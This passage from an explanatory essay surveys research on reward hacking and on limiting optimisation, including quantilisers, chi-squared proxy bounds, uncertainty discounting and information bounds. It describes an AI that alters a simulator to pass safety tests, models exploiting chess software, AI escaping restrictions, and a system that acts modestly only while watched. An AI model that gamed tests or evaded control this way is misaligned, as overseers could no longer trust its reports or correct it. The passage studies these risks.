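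Some people think corrections of this kind largely solve the problem, and that statisticians have known how to make them for decades. They recommend subtracting a large allowance for uncertainty, perhaps five standard deviations, which would make the AI leave the marsh alone for now. The AI need not stay this cautious, because it has a reason to look for safe ways to learn more. If a survey of the villagers rules out the third candidate, draining one corner scores 11.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5, so it beats leaving the marsh alone even after the deduction. Draining the whole marsh still does worse than leaving it alone, because the two remaining candidates give it such different scores.

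This works if the villagers' real wishes are among the candidates. Suppose they also love the herons that nest in the marsh, but none of the candidates includes herons. A plan to turn the marsh into a fish farm might score 20 under all three. The candidates don't disagree, so there is nothing to correct for, and the fish farm wins under every rule in the table. Demski and Garrabrant point out that Bayesian learning, which updates the probabilities of a fixed set of hypotheses, generally guarantees little about choosing good actions unless the truth is in that set.

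If the list includes every possible account of human values, every plan is a disaster under some account, so all plans have equally terrible worst cases and the AI has no basis for choosing. As Carey notes, no strategy can ensure good performance against an unlimited set of hidden rewards. The designers therefore have to restrict the list, and any restriction might exclude the correct account. They can reserve some probability for values nobody has listed, but must then decide which plans would be bad under those values. The natural guess is the unfamiliar ones, which leads back to limiting how far the AI departs from trusted behaviour.

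### Correlated proxies

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, make that limit depend on how good the proxy is. They assume only that the proxy and the true reward have some correlation r across the situations and actions that occur under a trusted policy, and they don't need a list of candidate values. They define reward hacking as what happens when optimising such a proxy leaves people worse off than the trusted policy did.

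They measure the distance from the trusted policy by the χ² (chi-squared) divergence, which takes the proportional change in each action's probability, squares it, and averages the results over the trusted distribution. With gains measured in standard deviations under the trusted policy,

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)].

The square root is the most that error could have contributed to the proxy gain, so whatever exceeds it must be real.

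For a quantiliser, χ² is 1/q − 1. Suppose r = 0.9 and proxy scores are normally distributed. Choosing from the top 10% raises the average proxy score by 1.75 standard deviations, of which error could account for at most 1.31, so the true value rises by at least 0.5. Choosing from the top 1% raises the average proxy score by 2.67, but error could account for up to 4.34, so a rise in true value is guaranteed only if r is above about 0.96.

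The χ² measure also detects a change that the usual KL penalty misses when errors are heavy-tailed. In the earlier example, where a model scores above a million in one answer out of 100,000, the KL divergence is tiny but χ² is about 100 million. Laidlaw and colleagues report that a χ² penalty reduced reward hacking more than a KL penalty did in four settings, including training a language model on human feedback.

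The guarantee depends on knowing the correlation r, which raters can estimate only from cases they can judge. If they share a blind spot, they will overestimate r and let the AI move too far.

### A test of uncertainty-aware rewards

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, tested a method that distrusts rewards where estimates disagree. The AI learns five separate estimates of each action's value, and three simulated annotators also rate the rewards. The AI then ranks actions by

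average estimate / (1 + λ × uncertainty),

where uncertainty combines the disagreement among the estimates with the disagreement among the annotators, and λ sets the degree of caution. With λ = 2 and an uncertainty of 2, an action with an estimated value of 8 scores 1.6, so the AI prefers a certain 3.

In the main test, the AI moved around a 10 by 10 grid with a goal worth 10 points and three traps that gave a tempting proxy reward but were bad for the true objective. During the last 100 rounds of training, a standard learner visited traps about 4,290 times and Singha's method 274 times, or 93.6% fewer. In a smaller grid with one trap, the five estimates alone reduced visits from about 16 to 4, the annotators alone reduced them to 9, and both together reduced them to about zero.

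These results show that the method can respond to disagreement among annotators, but the experiment built that disagreement in. Singha programmed one annotator to rate the traps erratically and another to rate them as mildly attractive. Real raters might all like the same trap, as people did when the robotic hand only appeared to grasp a ball.

Some of the paper's figures also conflict. It gives the remaining gap between proxy and true returns in the small grid as 3.2, but the returns it lists, 9.1 and −4.0, are 13.1 apart. Even a gap of 13.1 would be a large improvement on the standard learner's 77.6.

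A more serious weakness lies in the formula itself, which penalises uncertainty only when the estimated value is positive. An action with an estimated value of −10 and the same uncertainty as before scores −2, so the AI would choose this possible disaster over a certain loss of 3. Subtracting the uncertainty, as in the marsh example, avoids this problem.

### Finding the breaking point

Each of these methods has a setting that somebody must choose, such as q, λ or the number of standard deviations. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can calculate in advance how much optimisation is too much. Training never produces a model that satisfies even its proxy objective perfectly, because the data, the model's size and the computing time are finite. To predict whether further optimisation will help or harm, developers would have to compare the tails of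 the resulting error and the true goal. That would require a mathematical description of the true goal, which would make the proxy unnecessary.

Maier and colleagues conclude that general-purpose AI needs a principled limit on optimisation. Developers could stop training early enough to leave a safety margin, or restrict the model's size so that it can't improve beyond a certain point.

The argument shows that developers can't calculate the breaking point beforehand, but they might still detect it as they approach. Gao and colleagues saw the true reward peak and then decline because they measured it with a second model. Developers could use fresh human judgements in the same way, provided that people can recognise the harm and it develops gradually, but Cross and colleagues' theorems allow for harm that appears suddenly. The argument also makes its own recommendation hard to follow, because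 developers who don't know where the breaking point is can't tell how much safety margin they have left.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much information a proxy must contain to be safe for a very capable AI. A consequentialist objective scores outcomes and ignores how the AI brought them about. In one example, an AI maintains the software for an electricity grid, and its proxy is based on the number of outages and on simulated safety tests. Most outages happen because sensors trigger a protective shutdown, so the AI loosens the safety thresholds and then alters the simulator to keep passing the tests, which could cause a catastrophic blackout. An AI that acted at random would do little damage, because it would be unlikely to write a change that the operators would accept.

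Their definition of catastrophe uses two reference points. One is the value people get from an AI that knows nothing about the world or their wishes, which is about what they have today. The other is the much lower value they get when a capable AI pursues an arbitrary goal. Catastrophe means falling below a chosen threshold, V, between the two. If the AI stays above the threshold on average, its proxy must contain at least

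(1/p) × KL(V, ε)

bits of information about what people want. Here p is the highest chance that a capable AI could bring about any given outcome, averaged over the worlds it might find itself in. The number ε is slightly above the value of pursuing an arbitrary goal, and KL(V, ε) is the divergence between a coin that lands heads with probability V and one that does so with probability ε.

With V = 0.5 and ε = 0.001, the second factor is about 4 bits. If p is one in a billion, the proxy needs at least 4 billion bits. A choice between two answers supplies at most one bit, so this would take at least 4 billion comparisons. Aouad and colleagues' largest set had 300,000. The factor 1/p appears because an AI told about one safe outcome may be unable to reach it and need alternatives. Marklund and colleagues expect the realistic requirement to be far higher, since describing a single outcome of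 a coding agent's work might take terabytes.

The theorem assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other, which rules out extrapolation. A second version lets the AI generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes but not between groups. Marklund and colleagues argue that the requirement could still be enormous, and leave more realistic kinds of generalisation to later work. A person who condemns cruelty to dogs reveals a good deal about how they view cruelty to pigs, so the bound may greatly overstate what an AI needs if it extrapolates well. The bound does show that the safety of a very capable AI would depend on how well it extrapolates, because no practical number of separate judgements could replace extrapolation.

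Marklund and colleagues have a more encouraging result on limiting capability, which they call Goldilocks' Law. They use a KL penalty to keep the AI near the best behaviour available without any knowledge of the world or people's wishes. They prove that, however few bits of information people can supply, some combination of proxy and penalty strength does better than that behaviour. The theorem requires only that the uninformed options sometimes differ in value. However, it doesn't show how to find the right combination, and the improvement could be tiny.

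### Lost benefits, competition and keeping the limits

Limiting bad surprises usually limits good ones too. If one in a million of the research plans that scientists might try would cure a disease, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 finds the cure at most one time in 10,000. If no scientist would ever think of the right plan, the quantiliser can't choose it. Marklund and colleagues point out that the great promise of superintelligent AI is that it could do things people don't know how to do, and that rewarding outcomes lets people ask for a cure without knowing how to find one. Taylor suggests choosing a narrow domain where the AI needs to have little impact and letting it act more freely elsewhere, which helps if the designers know where the danger lies.

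Competition puts anyone who adopts a limit alone at a disadvantage. If profits are normally distributed, a trading firm that reduces q from 0.01 to 0.0001 raises its AI's average result from 2.67 to 3.96 standard deviations above the broker's. The bound on harm rises from 100 to 10,000 times the broker's. The firm keeps the extra profit, but a market crash would hurt everyone, so each firm has a reason to loosen its limit even if they would all prefer that nobody did. A common limit would have to cover something outsiders can check, but q is a setting inside a company's own software.

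A capable AI might also remove its limits. Maier and colleagues argue that strong optimisation favours resistance to control, because an AI that escapes restrictions can usually score higher. They cite experiments in which advanced language models, told to beat a strong chess program, often exploited flaws in the game's software once they judged that they couldn't win within the rules.

Whether this applies depends on how the limit works. A maximiser with an outside restriction, such as a cap on its computing power, has a reason to get around it. A true quantiliser samples its actions instead of searching for the best one, so it would remove q only if it happened to sample an action that did so, which is at most 1/q times as likely as under the trusted distribution. But developers don't yet know how to train a system that reliably quantilises. A system that only behaved like a quantiliser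 during training could still be a maximiser that had learned to choose modest actions while people were checking.
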